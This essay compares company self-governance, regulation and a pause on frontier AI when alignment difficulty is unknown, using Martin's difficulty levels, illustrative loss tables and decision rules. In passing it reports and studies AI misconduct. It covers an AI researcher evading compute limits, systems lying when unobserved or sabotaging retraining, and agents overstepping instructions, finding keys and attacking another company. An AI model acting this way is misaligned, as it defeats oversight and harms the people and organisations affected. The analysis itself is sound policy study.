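# Choosing between self-governance, regulation and a pause in AI when the difficulty of alignment is unknown

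## What is being chosen, and what is unknown

Companies and governments are deciding how tightly to restrain the development of the most capable AI systems. They can let the companies set their own limits, bind the companies by law, or stop the work for a time, and in the autumn of 2026 influential people favoured different approaches. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They gave no figure for the first limit and named nobody to enforce it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills before Congress by 4 December that would let the US government block dangerous models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses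 training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had twice halted training of its newest models between July and September, while President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Nobody in this debate knows how hard it will be to make much more capable systems do what their developers intend.

### Alignment and the dispute over its difficulty

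Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a modern system on examples and feedback, watch how it behaves, and adjust, rather than writing the goals in as rules it must obey. A system that tests well may therefore have taken on the intended goal, or it may have learned what its testers reward. The difference shows only in work that testers cannot check, and there will be more such work as systems become more capable than people. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of strategy from the AI developer Anthropic, compares the problem to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Anthropic also warned that a world in which safety is essentially unattainable might look like one in which it is easy until very powerful systems exist.

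So researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, depending largely on whether they expect stronger systems to resemble weaker ones. If they do, engineers can find faults early and fix them as they go. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) leans toward this view. It predicts that there will be no single moment when AI becomes generally intelligent, and that safety will come from many imperfect layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea. The researcher Nate Soares has argued instead that systems will at some point suddenly start to plan far more widely, and that every method that worked on their predecessors will then fail.

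People also disagree about how capable an aligned AI has to be before it makes the world safer. Jan Leike and colleagues think that nobody has a method for aligning arbitrarily capable systems, but that we don't need one yet, because it would be enough to align a system that can take over alignment research. Anyone who thinks a far more capable system is needed will rate alignment as harder for that reason alone.

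In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested treating the difficulty of alignment as a probability distribution. His chart runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous question in the theory of computing) to "impossible", and each camp's opinion is a curve over that axis. Some readers take the axis to measure total effort, and others the kind of problem, including whether engineers get to learn from failures. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) takes the first reading and estimates that the safety work alone on steam engines, the second-easiest mark on the chart, took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over roughly two centuries.

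### Ten levels and three worlds

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) uses techniques instead of the historical comparisons to define levels of difficulty. Each level is defined by what would suffice to align AI powerful enough to transform society, and each technique builds on the ones below it.

| Level | What would be enough | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, so long as nobody sets the system a plainly bad goal | Easy |
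| 2 | Diligent training on human ratings of the system's behaviour | Easy |
| 3 | Human ratings extended by AI-generated feedback, to cover unusual cases | Easy |
| 4 | Oversight methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided | Intermediate |
| 5 | The same, improved by research that AI systems carry out | Intermediate |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the system's internal workings | Intermediate |
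| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems, to learn why they go wrong | Intermediate |
| 8 | A theory, in hand beforehand, of how AI systems generalise what they learn | Hard |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's systems | Hard |
| 10 | Nothing | Hard |

The scale's main divisions rest on two assumptions. The first is that past level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a system that understands its situation and earns perfect ratings has probably learned to please the raters. The second is that past level 7, a system makes the sudden jump that Soares describes, after which people can neither contain it nor safely experiment on it. Martin put the practice of 2023 between levels 2 and 3 and thought that the level required might rise with each generation of models. If it does, developers will have to improve their methods fast enough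 to meet the needs of each new model.

Martin's 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes what failure would look like in each band. At levels 1 to 3, a system openly pursues a badly specified goal. The follow-up's example is an automated AI researcher that tried to get around limits on its computing use because its objective was to finish the research and didn't include those limits. At level 4 or 5, a system behaves well when it expects to be checked but lies when it doesn't. By level 6, it has its own long-term goal and will pass up small gains while it waits for a large one. By level 7, it also sabotages attempts to retrain it. In the hard band, methods that worked on every weaker system fail on the first one powerful enough to make the failure irreversible.

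Real events can be hard to place on this scale. In 2024 Martin knew of no failure at level 4 or above outside deliberate experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions while gathering data from federal websites. These were level 2 problems if the agents overstepped because their tasks were vague, and level 4 problems if they did so because they expected to get away with it. The facts that Condon reports are consistent with either explanation.

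The follow-up divides the levels into easy (1 to 3), intermediate (4 to 7) and hard (8 to 10) worlds. Anthropic had already drawn a similar three-way split, but its pessimistic scenario is narrower than the hard world because it covers only a problem that is essentially unsolvable. The follow-up also sketches how different groups spread their probability over the levels. Many AI companies, judging by their public statements, put most of theirs on the easy levels and a little on the very hard ones. Some companies and many safety organisations spread theirs more evenly. Many advocates of a pause put most of theirs on the hard levels, and some alignment researchers have two peaks with less probability in between.

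Grouping the ten levels of difficulty into three worlds makes them easier to reason about but hides differences that matter to policy. Martin perceives a big jump in difficulty between levels 5 and 6, in the middle of the intermediate world. A sufficiently good test of behaviour still finds the fault at level 5, but at level 6 an inspector has to look inside the model. A law that required only behavioural tests before release would therefore protect people at level 5 and falsely reassure them at level 6. The hard world contains an even sharper divide. A pause could help at level 8, where a theory may eventually arrive, but at level 10 only a permanent pause would be long enough.

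### The three tiers

Self-governance covers limits that AI companies set for themselves or agree among themselves, with no legal force. OpenAI, for example, uses its Preparedness Framework to define thresholds of dangerous ability in its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The company had also just dealt with an incident in which one of its own models attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI chose to respond by pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

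Regulation means binding law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), ranging from a duty to disclose to a test that can block a release. Unlike under self-governance, someone outside the company can say no. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The MONITOR Act, one of the three bills in Congress, is near the strong end of this range because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which seems inconsistent with the president's remark about brakes.

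A pause is a halt to advancing the most capable models, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. OpenAI's September halt was conditional, as the company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Pacing falls between regulation and a pause. It deliberately slows the rate at which the most capable models advance without stopping it, while a testing law may not affect that rate. Altman and Brockman's proposal, which followed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from 1,134 staff at AI companies, is a version of pacing. It would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and its limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

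The tiers overlap. OpenAI's halt was a pause, but it was also self-governance because the company ordered it itself. Pacing can likewise rest on an informal agreement or a statute. Each tier also varies in scope, duration and the number of countries that take part, and these can matter as much as the tier itself. A "pause" can mean anything from stopping one company's training runs to a legal ban on superintelligence, for which a bill already exists. A licensing law might cover every developer in one country and none in another. Two people who both favour "regulation" may therefore disagree more than someone who favours regulation and someone who favours a short, conditional pause.

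### The two ways of getting it wrong

Over-response means choosing a stronger tier than the true difficulty of alignment requires. Its most obvious harm is lost benefits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of the November proposal, OpenAI credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments and strengthening cyber defence, and any delay postpones further benefits of this kind. Over-response can also cause backlash. If a government imposes a burdensome restriction and the danger fails to appear, voters and legislators may refuse the next restriction, even if it turns out to be needed.

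The third drawback, displacement, is that AI development shifts from restrained developers to less careful ones. OpenAI argues for shared rules on the ground that a cautious company acting alone falls behind, and it said its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Trump made the national version of this argument when he accused those who want to slow AI of trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Anthropic argued in 2023 that if the most safety-conscious groups hold back too far, they end up doing research on systems well behind the ones that matter. Unlike lost benefits, displacement can raise the danger that the restriction was supposed to lower. The risk of displacement is greatest when only one company or one country pauses.

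Under-response means choosing a weaker tier than the true difficulty called for, and it takes two forms. The first is recoverable harm. In the September incidents, OpenAI's agents found developer keys for a Department of Education data service and reposted material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The information in both cases was public, and OpenAI warned the agencies and stopped training while it added safeguards. Even far worse accidents, with deaths and ruined businesses, would leave people able to change the rules afterwards. The second form is permanent loss of human control, in which AI systems can resist correction and no later policy can take back what people have handed over. Loosening and tightening rules in response to accidents is a sensible plan for recoverable harm, but it prepares a government for loss of control only if the accidents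 come early enough and resemble what follows.

### Why difficulty does not settle the tier

Even if alignment were proved easy, there would still be a reason to impose rules on companies rather than let them regulate themselves. Martin points out that the danger of people misusing an aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align, so misuse becomes a relatively bigger problem if alignment is easy.

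Developers could fail to align AI even if alignment is easy. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Olah's chart, describes two ways this could lead to catastrophe. In the first, the methods that worked on the last model fail on the next, and the new system escapes before anyone can make the small fixes needed. In the second, a company knows how to align its system but skips the work because a rival is close behind. Several commenters reasonably objected that a problem people must solve on the first attempt is harder than building the steam engine. That objection doesn't apply to the second route, which concerns how companies behave. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, accepts that people could fail in the steam-engine world but does not expect them to. The reply gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment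 even if alignment is easy and today's methods carry over to superintelligence.

The number of careless developers therefore matters separately from the difficulty of alignment. A careful company's own commitments might address most of the danger if it is far ahead of its competitors. But if ten companies are at the frontier and one is careless, the commitments of the other nine don't restrain it.

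The right choice also depends on how fast AI progresses. The follow-up to Martin's scale holds that the ordinary cycle of incident reports, patches and regulation suits levels 1 to 3, assuming progress is not too fast for it. Engineers had two hundred years to make steam engines safe. If alignment needs a similar number of person-years but capable systems arrive within a few years, even a modest problem can go unsolved. *How hard a problem is alignment* says the work will "very likely not" be done in time. If so, pacing could be the right choice even though no single technical step is very hard.

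The case for regulation depends on the government's competence. A licensing law helps only if the agency behind it can tell a sound demonstration of safety from a poor one, on systems that its own staff did not build. All three bills in Congress would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which would first have to hire staff. The White House's SI Force has meanwhile given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A weak regulator can impose most of the burden of a strong one while providing little of the protection. A pause requires less technical judgement from a regulator than licensing does, but more ability to detect who is still training AI systems.

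## Comparing the tiers with a worked decision table

The rows of the decision table are the easy, intermediate and hard worlds, and the columns are the three tiers. Each cell gives the loss from choosing that tier in that world. All the numbers are invented to show how the comparison works and which inputs matter most, and they are not estimates of the real risks.

Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units, so each percentage point of risk adds one unit of expected loss. Self-governance itself causes no loss, regulation causes a loss of 1 unit, and a pause causes a loss of 6, mostly by delaying benefits. Each cell in the table adds the expected loss from catastrophe to the loss from the policy.

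| World | Self-governance | Regulation | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 6 = 6.5 |
| Intermediate | 20 + 0 = 20 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Hard | 80 + 0 = 80 | 65 + 1 = 66 | 35 + 6 = 41 |

Some risk remains in the easy world because a hurried company can skip safety work that it knows how to do. In the hard world, a pause still leaves a 35% risk because it may end before anyone has found the missing theory. The regulation column is for a competent regulator. If the regulator's tests caught nothing, the risks would be the same as under self-governance, but regulation would still add one unit of loss. The losses would be 2, 21 and 81, worse than self-governance in every world.

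With a competent regulator, each tier is the best choice in one of the three worlds, so the decision depends on how likely each world is. The usual method is to calculate each tier's expected loss by multiplying its loss in each world by that world's probability and adding the results. For someone who assigns the three worlds probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a pause has an expected loss of 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 41 = 14.75.

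| Chance of easy / intermediate / hard | Self-governance | Regulation | Pause | Best tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 22.5 | 16.65 | 14.75 | Pause |
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 9.35 | Regulation |
| 99 / 1 / 0 | 1.19 | 1.58 | 6.55 | Self-governance |

A pause is the better choice in the first row, even though that row implies an 80% chance that regulation would have turned out better, because wrongly choosing regulation does more harm than wrongly choosing a pause. A pause is 5 units worse than regulation in the easy world and 2 units worse in the intermediate one, but regulation is 25 units worse than a pause in the hard world.

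If the probabilities of the easy and intermediate worlds stay in a 5-to-3 ratio, a pause becomes a better choice than regulation once the probability of the hard world reaches about 13%. Two officials who put that probability at 10% and 20% should therefore choose different tiers, even though both think alignment is probably not that hard.

### A threshold for responding strongly

With only two worlds and two policies, the comparison reduces to a single formula. Let p be the chance of the hard world. A strong response loses C relative to a weak one if the world is easy, and avoids a loss of B if the world is hard. Its expected loss is (1 − p) × C, and the expected loss it avoids is p × B. The strong response is therefore better when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + B).

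For a pause against self-governance, C is 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 and B is 80 − 41 = 39, so the threshold is 5.5/44.5, or about 12%. The threshold is well below one half because the loss from doing too little is about seven times the loss from doing too much.

The formula compares only two options at a time, which can mislead. Regulation beats self-governance once p passes 3.4%, and a pause beats regulation only above 16.7%. At 12%, a pause and self-governance tie with expected losses of about 10.8, while regulation has an expected loss of only 9.5. Anyone who compares only a pause with self-governance will therefore recommend a pause when p is between 12% and 16.7%, even though regulation has a lower expected loss in that range.

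Doctors know this rule as the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer devised for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. This is C/(C + B) with H in place of C. Thresholds in medicine vary widely for the same reason they do here. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

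Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. It happens when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, and then enter that event as both a probability and a loss. An easy way to make this mistake in the AI debate is to replace p, the chance that alignment is hard, with "p(doom)", a person's overall probability of catastrophe from AI. Catastrophe may or may not follow if alignment is hard, and p(doom) also depends on the policy. Someone with the 50/30/20 beliefs should give a p(doom) of 22.5% under self-governance, 15.65% under regulation and 8.75% under a pause.

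### What it would be worth to know the answer

If decision-makers knew which world was real before choosing, they could pick the best tier for it. The losses in the three worlds would then be 1, 9 and 41, and the expected loss at 50/30/20 would fall from 14.75 to 11.4. The difference of 3.35 units is the value of perfect information, and it is more than half the loss that the pause itself causes. Evidence about difficulty could be worth at most this much to the decision, though research that also makes AI safer could be worth more.

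All of this value comes from discovering that the pause is unnecessary, which saves 5.5 units if the world is easy and 2 units if it is intermediate. With the more optimistic 70/25/5 beliefs, which favour regulation, perfect information is worth only 1.6 units, and 1.25 of those come from the chance of discovering in time that the world is hard.

Partial information would be nearly as valuable. At 50/30/20, learning only whether the world is hard is worth 3.1 units, because regulation is a tolerable choice in the other two worlds. Learning only whether the world is easy is worth 2.75 units. If real losses follow roughly this pattern, researchers who want to inform policy should focus on distinguishing the hard world from the other two.

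These figures assume that gathering the evidence has no downside and that it arrives before the decision. Both assumptions may be false. If developers can get the evidence only by training more dangerous models, the added risk must be subtracted from the evidence's value. In the hard world, the most convincing evidence may be an irreversible failure, which would come too late to act on.

### Choosing without probabilities

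Some people will not assign probabilities to the three worlds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes two rules they could use. The first is minimax regret. An option's regret in a given world is how much worse it does there than the best option would have done, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret in each world | Self-governance | Regulation | Pause |
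|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Intermediate | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Hard | 39 | 25 | 0 |
| Largest | 39 | 25 | 5.5 |

Minimax regret selects the pause by a wide margin. The second rule, maximin, also selects it. Maximin compares only the worst loss under each option, which is 80 for self-governance, 66 for regulation and 41 for the pause. Manski points out that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. They disagree if we add a fourth world in which catastrophe is certain under every option, with losses of 100, 101 and 106. Maximin then selects self-governance, which has the smallest loss in that world. Minimax regret still selects the pause, whose largest regret rises only to 6.

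Minimax regret is the more sensible of the two, and researchers use it on real problems where experts cannot agree on a model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates the regret of each candidate climate policy under each model structure and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. But the rule depends on judgements of probability more than it seems to, because deciding which worlds are credible enough to list requires a rough judgement of how likely they are. Once listed, the hard world has the same influence whether its chance is 0.1% or 90%. If it is left off as too far-fetched, the largest regrets become 11, 0.5 and 5.5, and the rule selects regulation.

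Minimax regret can also recommend hedging. Manski shows that, under this rule, a planner who can give different patients different treatments should divide patients among the treatments. A government can't hedge this way against a catastrophe that would reach everyone. Stopping half of the leading companies does not protect half of the population, and the remaining companies may take over the work.

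### When a pause sends the work elsewhere

The table is based on the assumption that a pause never increases the risk. Suppose instead that a pause shifts work to less careful developers, which raises the hard-world risk under a pause from 35% to 60%. The pause's hard-world loss then rises from 41 to 66, and its expected loss at probabilities of 50/30/20 rises to 19.75. Regulation now has the lowest expected loss, at 16.65.

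At 60%, the pause ties with regulation in the hard world and is worse in the other two, so no set of beliefs could make it the better choice. Decision theorists call such an option weakly dominated, and Manski reports a consensus among them against choosing one.

When a pause causes less displacement, the choice between it and regulation depends on the probabilities given to the three worlds. At 50%, 30% and 20%, the two options tie when displacement raises the hard-world risk under a pause by 9.5 percentage points, to 44.5%. At 10%, 30% and 60%, they tie when it raises that risk by about 23 points. Two people who agree on how much displacement a pause would cause may therefore still disagree about pausing. How much it would cause is an empirical question that experts dispute.

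### Starting with regulation and pausing later

Governments can also adopt a staged policy, which starts with regulation and moves to a pause if a trigger, a condition stated in advance, is met. Let q be the chance that the pause starts in time if the world is hard. The late pause brings the hard-world loss to 45, which is 4 units worse than pausing at once but 21 better than never pausing. At 50/30/20, the staged policy has an expected loss of 16.65 − 4.2q, since 0.2 × 21 is 4.2. This is below the immediate pause's 14.75 only if q exceeds 1.9/4.2, or about 0.45.

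That is more demanding than it may sound, because clear evidence has to appear before the catastrophe, somebody has to recognise it, and a government has to act on it in time. If these steps have chances of 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, q is 0.448 and the immediate pause is very slightly better.

The trigger may also fire when it shouldn't. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in the easy and intermediate worlds, and assume that a false alarm there results in the same loss as pausing from the start. This adds 3.1f to the expected loss, because an unnecessary pause is 5 units worse than regulation in the easy world (weight 0.5) and 2 units worse in the intermediate one (weight 0.3). The staged policy is now better than an immediate pause only if 4.2q − 3.1f > 1.9. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, q has to exceed 0.6. A trigger that is equally likely to fire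 in every world cannot meet this condition, because the left side is then at most 1.1.

A fairly good trigger, with q at 0.8 and f at 0.1, gives an expected loss of 13.6 and beats all three fixed tiers at 50/30/20. At other beliefs, whether to use it depends on two thresholds, as with a medical test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows that a doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between. With the easy and intermediate worlds again in a 5-to-3 ratio, the thresholds for this trigger are about 2% and 30%. If the hard world is less likely than 2%, false alarms add more expected loss than the trigger prevents, and plain regulation is better. If it is more likely than 30%, waiting for the trigger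 is too dangerous.

This simple version ignores how long each stage lasts and how far each limit should tighten, both of which a formal model of staged limits has to define.

### How drug approval weighs the same two errors

How sensitive a trigger should be depends on how likely the hard world is and how much loss each error causes. In this example, a loose trigger fires in 90% of hard worlds and 40% of the others, while a strict one fires in 60% and 5%. With probabilities of 50/30/20, the loose trigger is slightly better, with an expected loss of 14.1 against 14.3. With probabilities of 70/25/5, the strict one is clearly better, at 6.2 against 7.3, and the loose one is worse than having no trigger.

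Drug regulators face a similar choice. A clinical trial can lead them to approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or to reject one that does (a Type II error). By convention, trials allow a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses 2010 US data on the burden of each disease to calculate the rate that would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the convention. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the convention is too lenient for that disease.

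An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), shows where such figures come from. It assumes that a new drug is as likely to work as not. On a scale where death counts as 1, side effects count as 0.07 per patient. Missing an effective drug counts as much as the harm from the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Rejecting an effective drug is thus about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, and somewhat less bad for prostate cancer. A larger trial leads to fewer errors but exposes more people to a useless drug or delays an effective one, so the calculation sets the trial's size and approval threshold together. The resulting trial size is 1,027 patients per arm for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

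Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from a regulator's standard to the priorities it implies. The usual 2.5% standard, with a 90% chance of approving an effective drug, is the best design only for a disease with a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 leading causes of death they examined. The same method works on the AI table. A government that gives the hard world a 20% chance and the easy world 80%, and still prefers self-governance to a pause, is acting as if the loss from a pause were more than 9.4 units instead of 6. Its critics can then ask what accounts for the extra loss.

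The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not adopted this method. It published guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial data with prior evidence, for medical devices in 2010 but not for drugs until 2026, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The first approach to trial design in the new draft guidance is still to calibrate to the Type I error rate, the old standard, as *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) noted with some disappointment.

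The drug analysis is better evidence that weighing errors against each other is coherent than that it would work for AI. Regulators judge many drugs, so a rule that is right on average does well over time, and they can use hospital records to estimate the harm errors cause. No such records exist for choosing a tier, and if alignment is hard, a mistake may kill everyone, leaving no later decisions to make up for it.

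### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The most common objection is that the inputs are guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a trusted model or personal judgement. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases, and nobody has a model of it like the one scientists use to estimate the risk from asteroids. That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among specialists in forecasting was 0.38%. Estimates near the top of the first group were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the second, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

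Track records can't settle who is right, because errors about rare events barely affect forecasters' scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such forecasts, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject.

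Their objection applies to the table's cells as well as to the beliefs about the three worlds. The median forecasting specialist's estimate of 0.38% is lower than the 1% risk that the table gives self-governance in the easy world. A forecaster with that estimate would want to change the table's numbers before discussing which world is real. The same objection applies to minimax regret, because it uses the same cells.

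Defenders of forecasting reply that stated probabilities at least make people accountable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that they show who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement scenario planning. A second reply is that people who decline to state a probability still rely on one. If only the easy and hard worlds are possible, a government that accepts the table's losses and sticks to self-governance is acting as if the hard world had a chance below 3.4%. One reader of the essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor say is likely. Their answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle is defensible, but it is a judgement about how to weigh the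 two errors, and forecasting can't establish it.

Decision-makers also only need to know which side of a threshold their probabilities fall on, not the exact values. In the table, regulation beats self-governance for anyone who gives the intermediate world more than about a 4% chance, even if they rule out the hard world. The case for a pause over regulation at 50/30/20 is much more fragile. It disappears if the chance of the hard world falls from 20% to 13%, and nobody can measure the difficulty of alignment that precisely. The objection therefore weakens the case for a pause much more than the case for regulation.

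Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Regulation in the table suits a range of estimates, but it falls slightly short of the second condition because it is half a unit worse than self-governance in the easy world. A disclosure law that also reduced ordinary fraud might meet both conditions.

### What the unit of loss hides

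The table measures catastrophe and delay in the same units, and deciding how to weigh one against the other is a moral choice. A pause counts as a loss of 6 units and a catastrophe as a loss of 100, but the 6 might include people who die waiting for a treatment that AI would have found sooner, and the 100 might or might not include people who would otherwise have been born. The single total also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that policies are harder to justify when their burdens fall unevenly, and a restriction would burden developers who rely on openly released models more than most.

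The result depends heavily on this exchange rate. At 50/30/20, regulation overtakes the pause if the loss from pausing rises from 6 units to 8. Doubling the loss to 12 raises the threshold for preferring a pause to self-governance from 12% to 26%. If catastrophe counts ten times as heavily because it would also deprive future generations of their lives, the threshold drops to 0.2%. At more than twelve times, a pause beats self-governance even when everyone knows that alignment is easy, because halving a 1% risk then outweighs everything lost by pausing. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake overrides any probability, however small. The comparison fits the extreme weights but not the original table, where catastrophe is about 17 times as bad as a pause and the hard world has a one-in-five chance.

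Defenders reply that every policy already contains an exchange rate and that writing it down lets people argue about it. Manski leaves it to society to decide what counts as welfare and to researchers to say which states of the world are credible. He also concedes that when no option dominates the others, an analyst can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare five proposals for governing AI and make a similar case for spelling out assumptions. They find that most of the proposals rely on skilled staff and formal processes but differ on which techniques reduce risk. They argue that investing in what the proposals share lets policymakers act now while keeping their later options open.

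Medical researchers have gone further by asking the people affected. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company that fears lawsuits. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* describes using patients' preferences to set how much uncertainty a trial should tolerate. A government could similarly ask its citizens how long they would wait for the benefits of AI in exchange for a lower risk. But it could not survey future generations, and the weight they are given in the total can move the threshold from 12% to a fraction of 1%.

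## The case for company commitments and light rules

People who favour light rules would first object to the decision table's assumption that regulation by a competent agency lowers the risk of catastrophe in every world. They think badly aimed regulation can raise the risk, and that nobody yet knows enough to aim regulation well. Suppose regulation raises the easy-world risk from 1% to 1.5% instead of halving it. Someone who rules out the hard world should then prefer self-governance as long as the intermediate world has less than a 12% chance. In the original table, that threshold was about 4%.

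Narayanan and Kapoor set out the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They doubt that forecasts of AI catastrophe can guide policy. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool without needing drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. They still consider AI a major technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet.

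### Why they expect time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them. Methods may improve suddenly, but the other two steps take years or decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that used as one of its inputs whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

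Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch misalignment early, because they give a system consequential work only after it has done less consequential work well. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips quickly and tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. A deceptive system might pass such trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They see deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as access to a system's internal workings. Their position relies on alignment being no harder than about level 6 on Martin's scale.

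They also believe that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development. If they are right, slowing development does little for safety, and rules about training regulate the wrong stage.

### Resilience before restriction

Policymakers face a dilemma because some defences against a superintelligence make ordinary misuse harder to manage. Nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, might help contain a superintelligence. But it leaves many applications dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model can expose all the applications that use it, and it confines much of safety research to the staff of a few companies. Promoting open models has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, so they look for policies that would still work even if they themselves are wrong.

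They call their overall strategy resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. It includes early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They describe these measures as "no regret" policies. They put open models and competition among regulators in a separate category, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say governments should pursue this second group cautiously and be ready to change course.

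Reducing uncertainty is a policy goal in its own right. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on how criminals use AI, because the existing incident database relies on news reports. They also accept that monitoring AI's failures may require regulation. Their "light rules" therefore include some binding ones. But they resist rules that stop people from building or releasing a model.

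*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, distinguishes interventions by how extraordinary they are. An intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper rates voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and controls on chip exports as modest. Licensing that restricted open models would be far more extraordinary.

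Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, and proposed mandatory backdoors. Courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, but the remedy was better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than limits on access to computers. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

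The weak point of this programme is that governments have to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, that the US federal government is bad at this, and that even measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing, had produced no concrete federal action. If a government rejects restrictions in favour of resilience and then fails to fund resilience, it ends up with neither. Resilience also works only if people can recover from the harm, so it offers little protection against a permanent loss of control.

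### How a company safety framework works

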